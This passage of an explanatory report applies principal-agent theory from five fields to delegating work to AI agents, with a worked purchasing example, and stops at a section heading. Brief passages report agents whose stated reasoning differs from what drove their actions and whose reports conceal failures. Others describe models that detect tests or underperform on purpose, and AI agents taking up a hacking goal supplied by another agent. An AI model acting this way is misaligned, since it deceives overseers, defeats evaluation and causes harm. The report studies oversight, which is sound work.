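# Delegating Tasks to Autonomous Agents Without Continuous Supervision: The Principal-Agent Problem Across Five Fields

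## The problem and the five fields that study it

The principal–agent problem is the difficulty of relying on someone else to do a task when you cannot see everything they do or know. The principal is the person or body that delegates the task and wants the result. The agent is whoever or whatever carries it out, with some discretion over how. Patients rely on physicians in this way, shareholders on managers, and landlords on tenant farmers. The principal usually delegates because the agent has time or skill that the principal lacks, and without that time or skill the principal has difficulty judging the work.

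Economists divide the problem into two types, which Kenneth Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, called hidden action and hidden information. Hidden action, or moral hazard, means that the principal cannot see what the agent does after the handover. The principal cannot work this out from the results alone, because luck affects them too. A poor harvest may come from bad weather or from an idle tenant. Hidden information, or adverse selection, means that the agent knows something about itself or the situation that the principal does not. In one of Arrow's examples, a factory manager in a planned economy knows how much the plant could produce and has reason to understate it. When information is hidden, the principal may observe every action and still not know whether it was the right one.

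Nearly all instructions are incomplete, meaning they do not say what to do in every case that can arise, so even a perfectly loyal agent has to fill gaps. Arrow pointed out that the costs of writing detailed terms, understanding them, and establishing which one applies push people towards simple contracts. The economist Oliver Hart helped found a branch of contract theory in the mid-1980s on the premise, as the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings summarise it, that no contract can specify every eventuality.

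Suppose a company lets an AI agent place 1,000 purchase orders a month. The agent reads stock levels and suppliers' quotes, picks a supplier and a quantity, and sends an order that the company must pay for. Nobody sees which quotes the agent skipped, which is hidden action. The agent may also have seen a supplier's notice of a coming shortage and left it out of its report, which is hidden information. Its instructions are to keep the stockroom full at a reasonable price, but they do not cover the case where the only supplier with stock wants cash in advance.

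### What it costs to act through an agent

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, gave economists their standard account of what delegation costs. In their definition, an agency relationship exists when a principal hires an agent by contract to do some work and leaves part of the decision-making to the agent. Agency cost is then the sum of three amounts:

- monitoring expenditures, which the principal pays to keep the agent's conduct close to what the principal wants;
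- bonding expenditures, which the agent pays to guarantee that it will not harm the principal, or to ensure compensation if it does;
- the residual loss, which is the money value of the gap that remains between the agent's decisions and the ones that would have served the principal best.

Suppose the purchasing company spends $3,000 a month on checks and rules. The AI agent has no money of its own, so its vendor spends $500 on a guarantee against duplicate orders. Orders that a careful buyer would never have placed still cost the company $2,500. The total agency cost is $6,000. If another $2,000 of checking would prevent only $1,000 of bad orders, the total would rise to $7,000, so the company is better off accepting the bad orders. Some residual loss is therefore normal in a well-run delegation and does not show that the principal has been careless.

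"Monitoring" has a wider meaning here than in ordinary speech. Jensen and Meckling included budget restrictions, pay policies and operating rules as well as observation, so a spending cap on each order counts as monitoring even if nobody ever looks at an order. They also wrote that the principal-agent problem exists at every level of management and in all cooperative efforts, including the co-authoring of their own paper.

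Their argument assumes two parties who each pursue their own welfare. People dispute whether an AI agent has interests, but the residual loss does not depend on whether it does, since an agent that misreads a quote can cost the company as much as a buyer who took a bribe.

### What an AI agent is, and what its principal cannot see

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on the world. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an agent usually consists of a general-purpose AI model and software that connects it to tools such as a memory, a web browser and a computer interface. Users often state the goal in plain language, and agents already automate tasks such as online purchasing.

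Autonomous agents differ from ordinary automation in that they choose the steps themselves. Under the definition used in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), a language model decides during the task which actions to take, in what sequence, and how many. A task may take a handful of steps or thousands, and later steps use the output of earlier ones. A wrong stock figure near the start can therefore distort an order much later, even though every step in between looks sensible.

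*How are AI agents used?* (2026) distinguishes an agent's tools, which define what it can do, from its autonomy, which depends on how people configure the system. The same purchasing agent, with the same tools, could wait for a click before each order or send all 1,000 orders unprompted.

In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) identify three reasons why the principal of such an agent knows less than the agent. Their argument is mainly about AI agents that supervise other AI agents, but most of it also applies to a human principal.

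A language model works from a context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. Before placing one order, the purchasing agent may fill that window with forty quotes, a supplier's terms and a month of delivery complaints. The company receives only the order, so the rest is what economists call private information, even though nobody set out to conceal it.

**Opaque internals.** The model's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers set during training. Engineers with access to the model can read every parameter, but it is much harder to work out what computation the parameters perform together. Inspecting the agent therefore does not show the company how it will treat an unfamiliar supplier.

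Many agents write out their reasoning as they work, but the principal may see only part of it or none. An explanation the agent gives afterwards is newly generated text and may not match what happened. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite evidence that an agent's stated reasoning can differ from what drove its actions, and that its reports can conceal failures. Models that reason in internal numerical states instead of words would show the principal even less of their reasoning.

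Rauba and colleagues argue that better tools would not close this gap, because someone would still have to process everything the tools let a supervisor see. They also argue that without such effort there would be little reason to delegate in the first place. This second claim goes too far, because some work is hard to do but easy to check, and a principal can sensibly delegate it while seeing everything that matters. Verifiability, meaning how easily and reliably one can check finished work, varies even within a single purchase order. Anyone can confirm that the total is correct, but confirming that the agent chose the best of forty suppliers requires reading all forty quotes.

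### Why the principal cannot simply watch

Constant supervision, the obvious remedy, can use up most of the time an agent saves. Suppose a human buyer needs ten minutes to prepare an order, and properly checking the agent's order takes eight because the checker has to read most of the same quotes. Over 1,000 orders, the company replaces about 167 hours of buying with about 133 hours of checking, and it also pays for the agent. According to Rauba and colleagues, monitoring stops being a practical alternative once it takes longer than the task.

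Those 133 hours would also be less effective than they seem, because attention fades. The best measurement comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is Anthropic's AI programming agent, which can ask its user to approve each command before running it. The company paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a plainly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. At 1,000 orders a month, a reviewer at the purchasing company would see roughly 50 prompts every working day.

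The study has limits. Anthropic was making the case for an automated check that replaces these prompts, and that check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in a practice environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than an employee spending the company's money. But other evidence supports the finding. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), some users deliberately stopped checking to save time, while others noticed only afterwards that they had stopped.

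People may become worse at supervising AI agents the longer they use them. Mitchell and colleagues see emerging evidence that continued use leads to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the more its operator's skill and understanding of the situation decline, until the operator is least ready to step in when it matters most. For example, a buyer who has not compared quotes for a year is less able to check the work of an agent that compares them.

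Requiring approval at every step also removes the benefit of delegating. Anthropic conceded in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which introduced the automated check, that users could not start a large task and walk away because the default was to ask before every file change and command. People respond by turning the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had enabled automatic approval, and the paper attributes that choice to the hundreds of prompts per session the user would otherwise have had to answer. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the user's files, so even an attentive reader could not have judged it.

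People can still supervise agents to some extent. Anthropic's users approve 97% of requests for single commands but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic data showing that experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. Principals seem to stay attentive when they review a few substantial decisions, but not when they face 1,000 small ones.

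### What each field asks

**Economics.** Economists ask what payment rule, fixed in advance and based on something the principal can observe, will lead the agent to make the choices the principal wants. They model the agent as an optimiser that weighs effort against reward and does what suits it best within its constraints. They also use the word "agent" very broadly. Arrow counted a careless driver as the agent and the person the driver hits as the principal, though he admitted that this was an odd use of language.

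**Law.** Lawyers would not call that driver an agent of the victim. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US agency law, requires both sides to agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control. It also makes the relationship fiduciary, meaning that the agent has a legal duty to act loyally and carefully in the principal's interest. Lawyers are chiefly concerned with authority, the power to act in ways that bind the principal. DeMott and Tan (2025) define agency partly by the agent's power to affect the principal's legal relations. They assume that the agent is a person who can consent and owe duties, and software does not obviously qualify.

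**Management.** Organisational researchers study how many employees a manager with limited attention can oversee, and how much the manager should leave to those employees, whose attention is also limited. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) apply several of the field's concepts to AI in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. Span of control is the number of workers one manager can effectively manage. The zone of indifference is the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without critical thought. Tomašev et al. argue that an AI agent's zone includes almost any request that does not trigger a safety filter, so a harmful misunderstanding can pass down a chain of agents without any of them objecting. They also draw on contingency theory, the view that no single structure suits every task.

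In **formal methods**, a branch of computer science, engineers write a specification, a statement of required behaviour exact enough for a machine to check, and then try to prove that a system meets it. The agent has traditionally been a program whose rules exist before it runs. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) writes that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal." He contrasts AI agents with software that keeps a computer cluster in a desired state. That software acts by itself for months, but a developer has fixed in advance how it responds to each observation. An AI agent works out its course of action after it receives the goal, so engineers have no complete plan to verify beforehand. They can still specify what must never happen, such as an order above a set sum.

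**Philosophy.** Philosophers ask what makes something an agent rather than an instrument, when it makes sense to trust it, and who deserves blame for what it does. Their model of an agent is a person who acts for reasons and can make a promise. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a range of cases, from a thermostat that pursues a temperature, to a chess engine that pursues checkmate, to a human who chooses and revises goals. It rejects the old objection that software has no goals and only its operator does. As evidence, it cites a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, after another AI agent had supplied that goal. The incident shows that an agent's immediate goal need not come from a person, but whether those agents wanted anything in the way a person does remains open.

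### The order of the steps

The purchasing company faces the problem as a series of decisions. It has to decide whether to delegate ordering, and to which agent. Then it writes instructions for cases it can only partly foresee, and limits what the agent can do in case those instructions fail. It looks for rewards or duties that will make the agent act in the company's interest, and it checks orders after they have gone out. It also needs escalation rules for when the agent must stop and hand a decision back to a person. If the agent passes part of the work to other agents, the company faces the same decisions about them, but can see less of what they do. When an order goes badly wrong, someone has to be held responsible for the loss.

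The five fields often propose similar remedies for these steps under different names. This may be because the problem has one underlying structure, because the fields borrowed from each other, or because the word "agent" has been stretched to cover cases as different as a tenant farmer and a language model. The report describes the remedies first because comparing the fields requires knowing how each remedy works and where it fails.

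## Deciding whether to hand over a task, and to which agent

The purchasing company first has to decide whether an agent should place its 1,000 monthly orders. A human buyer costs $12 an order and gets 1% of orders wrong, while the AI agent costs $1 an order and gets 3% wrong. For another $4 an order, a person can review each of the agent's orders and catch 80% of the mistakes. The reviewer misses the rest because $4 pays for little more than three minutes at the buyer's rate, which isn't enough time to reread forty quotes.

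The cheapest arrangement depends on what a mistake costs. The monthly totals are:

| Cost of a mistake | Human buyer | Agent alone | Agent with full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 | $13,500 | $5,500 | $5,900 |
| $400 | $16,000 | $13,000 | $7,400 |

If each mistake costs $150, for example, the agent alone costs $1,000 in fees and $4,500 in mistakes. Review adds $4 per order and prevents 0.024 mistakes per order (3% × 80%), so it saves money once a mistake costs more than about $167. Without review, the agent is cheaper than the buyer until a mistake costs $550, above which its extra mistakes cost more than the $11 it saves on each order.

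On these figures the reviewed agent always beats the buyer, because only 0.6% of its orders go out wrong. But that result depends heavily on reviewers catching 80% of mistakes. If they caught only 14%, roughly the share of testers who refused the dangerous command in Anthropic's study, review would not pay for itself until a mistake cost about $950, and the company should keep its buyer if a mistake cost more than $550.

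Relying on the average cost of a mistake can also mean missing the best arrangement. If a mistake costs $50 on 800 of the orders and $550 on the other 200, the average is still $150, and reviewing every order still looks like a waste. Reviewing only the 200 orders where a mistake costs $550 reduces the total cost to $3,660.

### How the task changes the answer

Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task that bear on delegation, three of which correspond closely to numbers in this calculation. Verifiability determines how much a review costs and how many mistakes it catches. Criticality, their word for the stakes, determines how much damage a mistake does, and reversibility determines how much of that damage the company can undo. Cancelling an order for standard bolts may take one phone call, but the company can't recover the money it spent on steel that a supplier has already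 cut to size. Tomašev and colleagues class drafting an external email as reversible and sending one as irreversible, so a company might let an agent draft emails freely but have a person send them.

They also propose a rule called contract-first decomposition. A principal hands over a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely, and otherwise splits it into smaller pieces until each piece can be verified that way. The rule works only when the quality of the whole is the sum of the quality of the parts. For example, if a company places 1,000 orders with one supplier, each order can pass every check, but the company will still run out of stock if that supplier goes bankrupt.

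Finding an agent, agreeing terms and verifying the result also take time and effort, however small the task. For a short, routine, low-stakes task, this effort can outweigh the value of the task, and the principal does better to skip the formalities or do the job directly.

### Values, accuracy and reach

The calculation doesn't distinguish between kinds of mistakes. An agent may order the wrong parts because it misjudges when they will arrive, or because it pursues the lowest price when the company would pay more for a dependable supplier. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) separates these causes by assessing an agent's values (how closely its goals match the principal's), accuracy (how good its beliefs are) and reach (which options are open to it). Strength in one can make up for weakness in another. For example, a client may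 be better off with a financial adviser despite fees the client would rather not pay.

They begin with a principal who would hand the agent any decision whatever. Take an agent that has exactly the principal's values, so that only its beliefs are in doubt. The principal totally trusts this agent if, for every quantity X and every threshold t,

E[X | the agent expects X to be at least t] ≥ t

where E is the principal's own expectation. In words, if the principal learned only that the agent expects at least t, the principal would expect at least t as well. Kevin Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021 that a principal should be willing to delegate every decision to such an agent if and only if this condition holds.

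The agent can meet this condition without being certain. Suppose one of two suppliers will deliver, and the company has no idea which. When the first will deliver, the agent gives it an 80% chance of delivering, and when the second will, the agent gives it a 90% chance. The agent therefore always picks the right supplier. If the right choice earns $1 and the wrong one loses $1, the company's expected gain is $0 if it chooses by itself and $1 if it delegates.

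However, a single exception violates the condition. Suppose the company, on hearing that the agent expects a new supplier to save at least $500, would expect a saving of only $300. It should not let the agent decide whether to pay $500 to switch, because the agent would switch whenever it expected to save at least $500, and the company would expect to lose $200 each time.

The requirement becomes stricter when the agent's values may differ too. Imagine that the principal learns everything the agent believes and wants. Write U(a) for the value the principal would then expect from an act a, and V(a) for the value the agent expects from it. Herrmann and colleagues prove that the principal should be willing to delegate every decision if and only if, for every set of beliefs and wants the agent might have and every pair of acts a and b,

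if U(a) > U(b), then V(a) > V(b).

The proof constructs a decision problem from any disagreement between the principal and the agent. Suppose that for some set of beliefs and wants the agent might have, the principal would prefer a and the agent would choose b. The agent is then offered two plans that are identical except when it has those beliefs and wants, in which case the first plan is to do a and the second is to do b. The agent would choose the second plan and the principal would choose the first, so the principal should not delegate this decision. The proof assumes that the agent knows its own beliefs and wants, and that every such combination of acts is available. It also needs two smaller assumptions, that an indifferent agent might choose either way and that the principal strictly prefers one guaranteed outcome to another.

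A purchasing company needs good choices about stock, not about every combination of acts, and it can delegate a narrow range of decisions to an agent it disagrees with. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, the principal thinks rain is 50% likely. The agent will forecast either 60% or 40%. The principal believes the agent is far too cautious, so it takes 60% to mean certain rain and 40% to mean none. The decision is whether to buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. Whatever the ticket costs, the principal does at least as well by letting the agent decide as by deciding without the forecast. But if the ticket costs 90 cents and the agent forecasts 60%, the agent turns down a ticket that the principal would have bought after hearing the forecast.

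Usually the principal must decide whether to delegate before knowing which decisions will come up. Herrmann and colleagues propose a score for this case. They treat each decision as an offer to accept or refuse, where refusing pays nothing. The loss L is the expected money lost on bad offers accepted plus the expected money missed on good offers refused. The gain G is the expected money made on good offers accepted. When both parties would face the same offers, the principal should delegate if L is no higher for the agent than for the principal. When their offers would differ, the principal should make the same comparison with L − G, calculated for each party over the offers it would face.

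Reach matters because the principal and the agent may have different options. In one example, Alice and Bob have identical beliefs and values. Alice can open three boxes, whose average payoffs are 2, 0 and −1.67. Bob can open those and two more, with average payoffs of 2.5 and 5. Alice scores −0.11 and Bob −1.57. Lower is better, so Alice should delegate to Bob, even if he charges a small fee. Greater reach can also do harm, because an agent that negotiates with unfamiliar sellers overnight will find both bargains and frauds that no human buyer would encounter.

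L − G can favour the party that earns less, because it counts missed gains against a party as well as counting actual gains in its favour. Suppose an agent meets only offers worth $10 and accepts half of them. It earns an average of $5 per offer but scores 0. A principal who meets only offers worth $1 and accepts them all has a lower score, −1, and so keeps the task despite earning a fifth as much. Comparing L alone avoids this problem when both parties meet the same offers, because the party with the lower L also earns more. When the offers differ, a company would do better to compare expected earnings.

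All of this assumes that principal and agent hold coherent beliefs and maximise expected value, which language models often do not. Herrmann and colleagues offer their results as a benchmark, and argue that trusting an opaque system with everything can only be harder. The purchasing company should therefore approve an agent for a particular kind of task, because being good enough to restock bolts does not qualify it to negotiate a lease.

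### Who should have the last word

The company could also let the agent propose orders while the company keeps the final decision. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A poorly informed boss has formal authority but not real authority, because although she has the right to overrule her subordinate, she does better on average by accepting his proposal than by choosing blindly.

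In their model, both sides investigate possible projects. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability p, and the agent with probability q. The principal's favourite project is worth B to her, and the agent's favourite is worth a fraction α of that. Leaving aside the cost of investigating, the principal can expect:

- pB + (1 − p)qαB if she keeps formal authority;
- qαB + (1 − q)pB if she gives it to the agent.

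Suppose the principal's preferred project is worth $100 to her (B), and there is a 0.6 chance (α) that the agent prefers the same one. The probability of being informed about the projects is 0.3 for the principal (p) and 0.4 for the agent (q). Keeping authority is then worth $46.80 to the principal, and delegating is worth $42. The difference comes entirely from cases where both are informed, because only then would the principal have grounds to overrule the agent's proposal. But a human agent has more reason to investigate when nobody can overrule the proposal. If q rises to 0.8 and p falls to 0.2, delegating is worth $52, because the agent's added initiative outweighs the principal's loss of control.

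This argument for delegating is weaker with software, because an AI agent probably reads as many quotes whether or not a person may overrule it. Delegating does save the company's own attention, which Aghion and Tirole treat as a scarce resource that ordinary accounts leave out. They argue that a firm should demand a higher return from activities it manages itself, because those use up its managers' time. If managers have no time to look into an order, p is zero and both expressions reduce to qαB, so approving each order changes nothing. A tired reviewer may still believe that she is deciding, whereas the principal in Aghion and Tirole's model knows that she is accepting proposals on trust.

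Their model suggests that the principal should keep a decision if it matters a great deal to her, if she already understands it well, or if the agent's preferences are far from hers. They observe that firms tend to centralise decisions about long-term investment and advertising, and often leave purchasing to their divisions. They also describe a middle course, contingent delegation, in which the agent acts without prior approval and the principal can reverse the decision afterwards at a cost. If cancelling an order costs $60, the company will cancel only when it would lose more than that by letting the order stand.

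Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that a principal often does better to delegate a decision than to ask the agent for advice and then decide. Asking for advice can seem safer because the principal hears what the agent knows and keeps control. Suppose a company needs between 0 and 100 units, with every quantity equally likely, and only the agent knows how many. The agent always aims for 10 more than the company needs, perhaps because its training penalised empty shelves. If the company delegates, it gets 10 units too many every time.

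If the company asks the agent for advice instead, it will expect exaggeration and discount the agent's figure. The agent will then exaggerate further, and exact numbers will stop being credible. The agent can credibly report only whether the need is below or above 30, and the company responds by ordering 15 or 65, the midpoints of the two ranges. The dividing line is 30 because an agent that knows the need is exactly 30 wants 40 units, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it gains nothing by misreporting. On average the company misses its true need by 14.5 units, compared with 10 if it delegates.

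Larger conflicts reverse the result. If the agent wanted 30 extra units, nothing it reported would be credible, but the company could order 50 without asking and miss by 25 on average. Dessein found more generally that the principal should delegate as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. He also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme, since an agent that expects a veto has reason to propose whatever will pass.

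The result assumes that the principal knows how the agent is biased. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) explain in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* that asking for advice can work better than delegating when the conflict of interest depends on facts that only the agent sees. Advice can also work better when the principal has private information, such as a plan to close a warehouse. In their laboratory experiment, managers and workers wanted the same project in three situations out of four and opposite projects in the fourth, and only the workers knew which situation they were in. Workers nearly always told the truth when interests matched and distorted their advice mainly when interests differed. Managers often kept the decision and asked for advice. A higher chance of conflict did not significantly change that choice, but it led managers who delegated to narrow the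 worker's options.

Delegating to an AI agent seems closer to the situation in this experiment than to Dessein's model. Herrmann and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume a principal knows an AI agent's bias. If they are right, Dessein's argument alone does not justify giving an AI agent the final decision, and asking it for advice first may be the better way to learn how its preferences differ from the principal's.

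### Choosing among agents

Hidden information also causes trouble before the handover, because a vendor usually knows more about its agent than a buyer does. Economists' classic remedy is screening, in which the less informed side offers terms that good and bad candidates will respond to differently. The purchasing company could charge vendors $20 for every mistaken order. A vendor whose agent gets 3% of 1,000 monthly orders wrong would pay $600 out of its $1,000 in fees. A vendor whose agent gets 10% wrong would owe $2,000, so it should decline. This works only if vendors know their own error rates and the company can detect the mistakes.

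Certificates and track records are the usual alternative. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent can build a good record by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks. They suggest replacing a single reputation score with a set of signed credentials, each covering a specific skill, such as translating legal documents. This keeps a good record in one field from being taken as evidence of competence in another, but the delegator then has to trust whoever issues the credentials.

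The company can also run its own test of the agent, but a small test can easily pass a bad agent or reject a good one. Suppose the company hires any agent that makes at most one mistake in 100 trial orders. An agent with a 3% error rate will pass about one time in five, and an agent as good as the human buyer will fail about one time in four. Rare disasters are even harder to rule out. An agent that causes a disaster in 0.3% of orders has a 5% chance of completing 1,000 trial orders without one. If each disaster costs $100,000, that agent would cost the company $300,000 a month on average.

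Benchmark answer keys are sometimes wrong, so a model can lose marks for a correct answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a well-known benchmark of expert-level questions. The review found that 16 of the reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible. The reviewers had picked text-only questions that needed several steps of reasoning, so the rate may not hold for the whole benchmark.

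A test also assumes that the agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which language models detected that they were being tested, or deliberately underperformed. These experiments took place in controlled settings and do not establish how often this happens in ordinary use. Agents may have reasons to hide their ability, a case the economists Bergemann, Koh and Morris have analysed. More trial orders would not solve this problem if the agent can tell them from real ones.

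A principal can learn whether to delegate from the results of real work. Herrmann and colleagues simulate a principal who repeatedly chooses between deciding and delegating, and who shifts towards whichever has produced better results so far. The principal settled on the right choice as long as results did not vary too much. But the agent has to make real mistakes before the principal can learn from them, so the method is better suited to buying bolts than to buying factory equipment, where a mistake does more harm.

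Even an accurate test result can become outdated when the agent changes. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, studied AI agents that make credit decisions. Banks often approve such an agent once, based on a benchmark, while an outside provider keeps updating the underlying model. In one of Han's experiments, a routine update moved an applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the threshold for a loan. An auditor with only the new model could not have reproduced the earlier refusal. Han argues that a bank should renew its authorisation whenever the model, the surrounding software or the retained evidence changes materially, and should require more evidence for an agent that refuses loans than for one that summarises applications. The purchasing company could follow the same rule by repeating its trial orders after every major update.

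### How reliable current models are

An error rate on its own does not show whether mistakes are random or recur in the same places. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. They wrote 544 questions in 136 groups of four close variants, and asked each model every question six times. They then calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it attempted each of the four variants in a group four times.

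The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but on average got all 16 answers right for only 85.8% of the groups. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on whole groups. Small differences between models on a single try became large ones on whole groups. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 on whole groups.

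If errors were random, a model that is right 97.8% of the time would answer all 16 correctly only about 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra did much better than that, so its errors must have been concentrated on particular questions. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every attempt, and half from questions on which its answers varied. Running an agent twice and comparing the results would therefore catch some errors but miss many.

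It is hard to predict which questions a model will get wrong. In most groups where one of the twelve best models made an error, it failed on only one variant and answered the other three correctly every time. A company may therefore learn less than it expects from a successful trial order for one size of bolt about how an almost identical order will go.

The broad type of task is a better guide. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The nine best models got all 16 answers right on 83% to 97% of the text-only groups, but on only 64% to 89% of the groups with images. An agent that has done well with typed invoices still needs a separate test on scanned ones. Paying for more reasoning helps mainly with text. When its reasoning effort went from low to high, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon improved from 55.1% to 97.5% on groups involving mathematics and rule-following, but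 only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision.

None of these figures can replace the 3% in the purchasing example. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had failed, and kept a group only if at least three out of four people had solved its original question. The models answered in one step without tools, while a purchasing agent may need many steps. If an order takes 16 independent steps and the agent gets each right 99% of the time, about 15% of orders will contain an error unless something catches it.

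The benchmark also doesn't show that people are more reliable. Individual participants got 90.8% of the original questions right, but nobody checked whether they could do so 16 times. People and models tended to struggle with different kinds of task, which is a reason to hope that a human reviewer will notice what an agent misses.

Consistency alone is also little reason to trust an agent with a task. Han found that a credit system could reproduce its decisions perfectly after it had stopped distinguishing between applicants. Similarly, a purchasing agent would be perfectly consistent if it always chose the first supplier on the list.

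### Decisions a principal may have to keep

The methods described so far judge a delegation by how the decisions turn out. The main philosophical objection is that it can also matter who makes them. Someone facing prison or dismissal from a job arguably has a claim to be judged by a person who understands what the loss means and can answer for the judgement. A machine would not satisfy that claim even if it reached the right verdict more often. Some other acts lose their point when an agent performs them. For example, an offender has not apologised if an agent wrote and sent the apology without the offender's knowledge.

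A fully autonomous agent would need to be trusted with moral decisions. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that people may never choose to allow this, since current agents severely lack the capacity to make such decisions. This argument is based on competence, so it would weaken as agents improved, but the claim to a human judge would remain.

Defenders of delegation can reply that keeping a human decision-maker harms people if the human makes more mistakes. Suppose a parole board wrongly refuses 3 prisoners in 100 and an agent would wrongly refuse 1. Keeping the board leaves two more people in every hundred wrongly in prison, and they can fairly ask what they gained from human judgement. Officials could also set the policy and remain answerable for it while an agent applied it to individual cases, much as junior staff apply rules they did not write.

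This reply is convincing when everyone agrees on what counts as a mistake, but less so when the decision itself partly determines that. For example, a company whose supplier faces disputed accusations of using forced labour has to decide how much suspicion it is willing to tolerate. Error rates cannot settle the question, because the company must answer it before it can count errors.

Keeping only formal authority would not answer the objection either. If a manager approves fifty dismissals in an afternoon because an agent recommended them, the employees have not received the human judgement they were owed. A principal who accepts the objection has to set aside enough time to consider each case and treat the agent's output as advice.

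## Writing instructions for an agent nobody will be watching

Once the purchasing company has decided which orders to hand over, it has to tell the agent what it wants. Suppose it starts with "Keep the stockroom full at a reasonable price." It could add detail for months and still leave gaps. Ten yes-or-no facts about an order, such as whether the supplier is new or the price has risen, combine into 1,024 situations, and twenty combine into more than a million. A company that places 12,000 orders a year will never meet most of those million, so writing a rule for each would waste money.

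More effort would not close every gap, because nobody can write a rule for an event nobody has thought of, and some standards are hard to put into words that an outsider could apply. A buyer and a supplier may both see that a batch of bolts is shoddy but be unable to prove it to a judge. Economists call such a fact observable but not verifiable.

Developers face the same problem when they train an AI model with a reward, a score for how good each output is. According to *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025), a complete contract with a language model would have to specify the right reward for every possible pair of input and output. Real tasks have too many pairs to list, and developers struggle to express human values as a score.

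### Deciding who fills the gaps

Economists have mostly asked who decides in cases that a contract doesn't cover. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, called this power residual rights of control, and defined the owner of an asset as the person who holds those rights.

One of their examples was insurance. Some American insurers own the client lists that their sales agents build. Others work with independent agents who own their lists, and those insurers can't approach the clients without the agent's consent. Suppose it takes an agent $600 worth of effort to find a loyal client whose renewals will earn $1,000. No contract can specify that effort, so the two sides bargain over the renewals later and split evenly whatever they gain by agreeing. If the insurer owns the list, the agent can expect $500 at best and won't make the effort. If the agent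 owns the list and could take the client to a rival for $800, he can expect $900, so the effort is worthwhile.

A company that uses an AI agent might hold back effort because it fears a bad bargain, though the agent itself does not. Suppose the company spends a year correcting the agent's orders, and the vendor keeps the record of those corrections. The vendor can then raise its price, because switching to another agent would mean starting the corrections again. A company that expects this has less reason to correct the agent carefully, so it should settle who owns the record before it signs.

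Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield (2018) applied incomplete contracting to AI by treating the objective a designer gives a system as a contract with gaps. They drew on an argument legal scholars had made to economists, that human contracts work despite their gaps because law and culture supply implied terms. A worker who has agreed only to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, but a robot rewarded only for delivered boxes has no reason to. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed research into AI systems that could fill gaps as people do, by working out what the surrounding law and culture would add.

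### A reasonable reading of the instructions

Under agency law, an agent has express authority to do what the principal spells out and implied authority to do whatever else it reasonably understands the task to require. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a principal who asks an agent to send a document by overnight mail without naming a courier. The agent may choose one. If the principal set a limit of $100 and a deadline of 10 a.m., the agent could reasonably pay UPS $95 instead of the US Postal Service $75, given recent problems with the mail. If it spent $150, it might have to pay the extra $50 itself.

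The test depends on what the agent could reasonably understand when it acted, so a sensible choice does not become unauthorised because it turned out badly. Suppose the purchasing company's buyer orders bolts from a supplier with a clean record, and the supplier's factory burns down the next day. The buyer had authority to place that order. If the fire had happened first and the buyer had read about it before ordering, the buyer probably would not have had authority, even under the same written instructions.

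Riedl and Desai compare express instructions to a programmer's specification, and implied authority to value alignment, which means making AI systems act in line with human values when their objectives are incomplete. They think current training already helps, because a model that is better at following instructions is also better at inferring what a user left out. But they also describe a case where the right inference is unclear, in which a shopping agent bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 including taxes and fees. Buying at the best available price is a sensible implied term for groceries, but after an outbreak of bird flu the agent has to weigh a very high price against going without a staple, and reasonable people would disagree about which to choose.

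The legal rule also works less well for software than for people. A human agent who exceeds his authority may have to pay, which gives him a reason to think about its limits, but an AI agent has no money to lose. And a court decides what was reasonable only after something has gone wrong, so the rule helps the company recover a loss more than prevent one.

### Stating the purpose and leaving the method open

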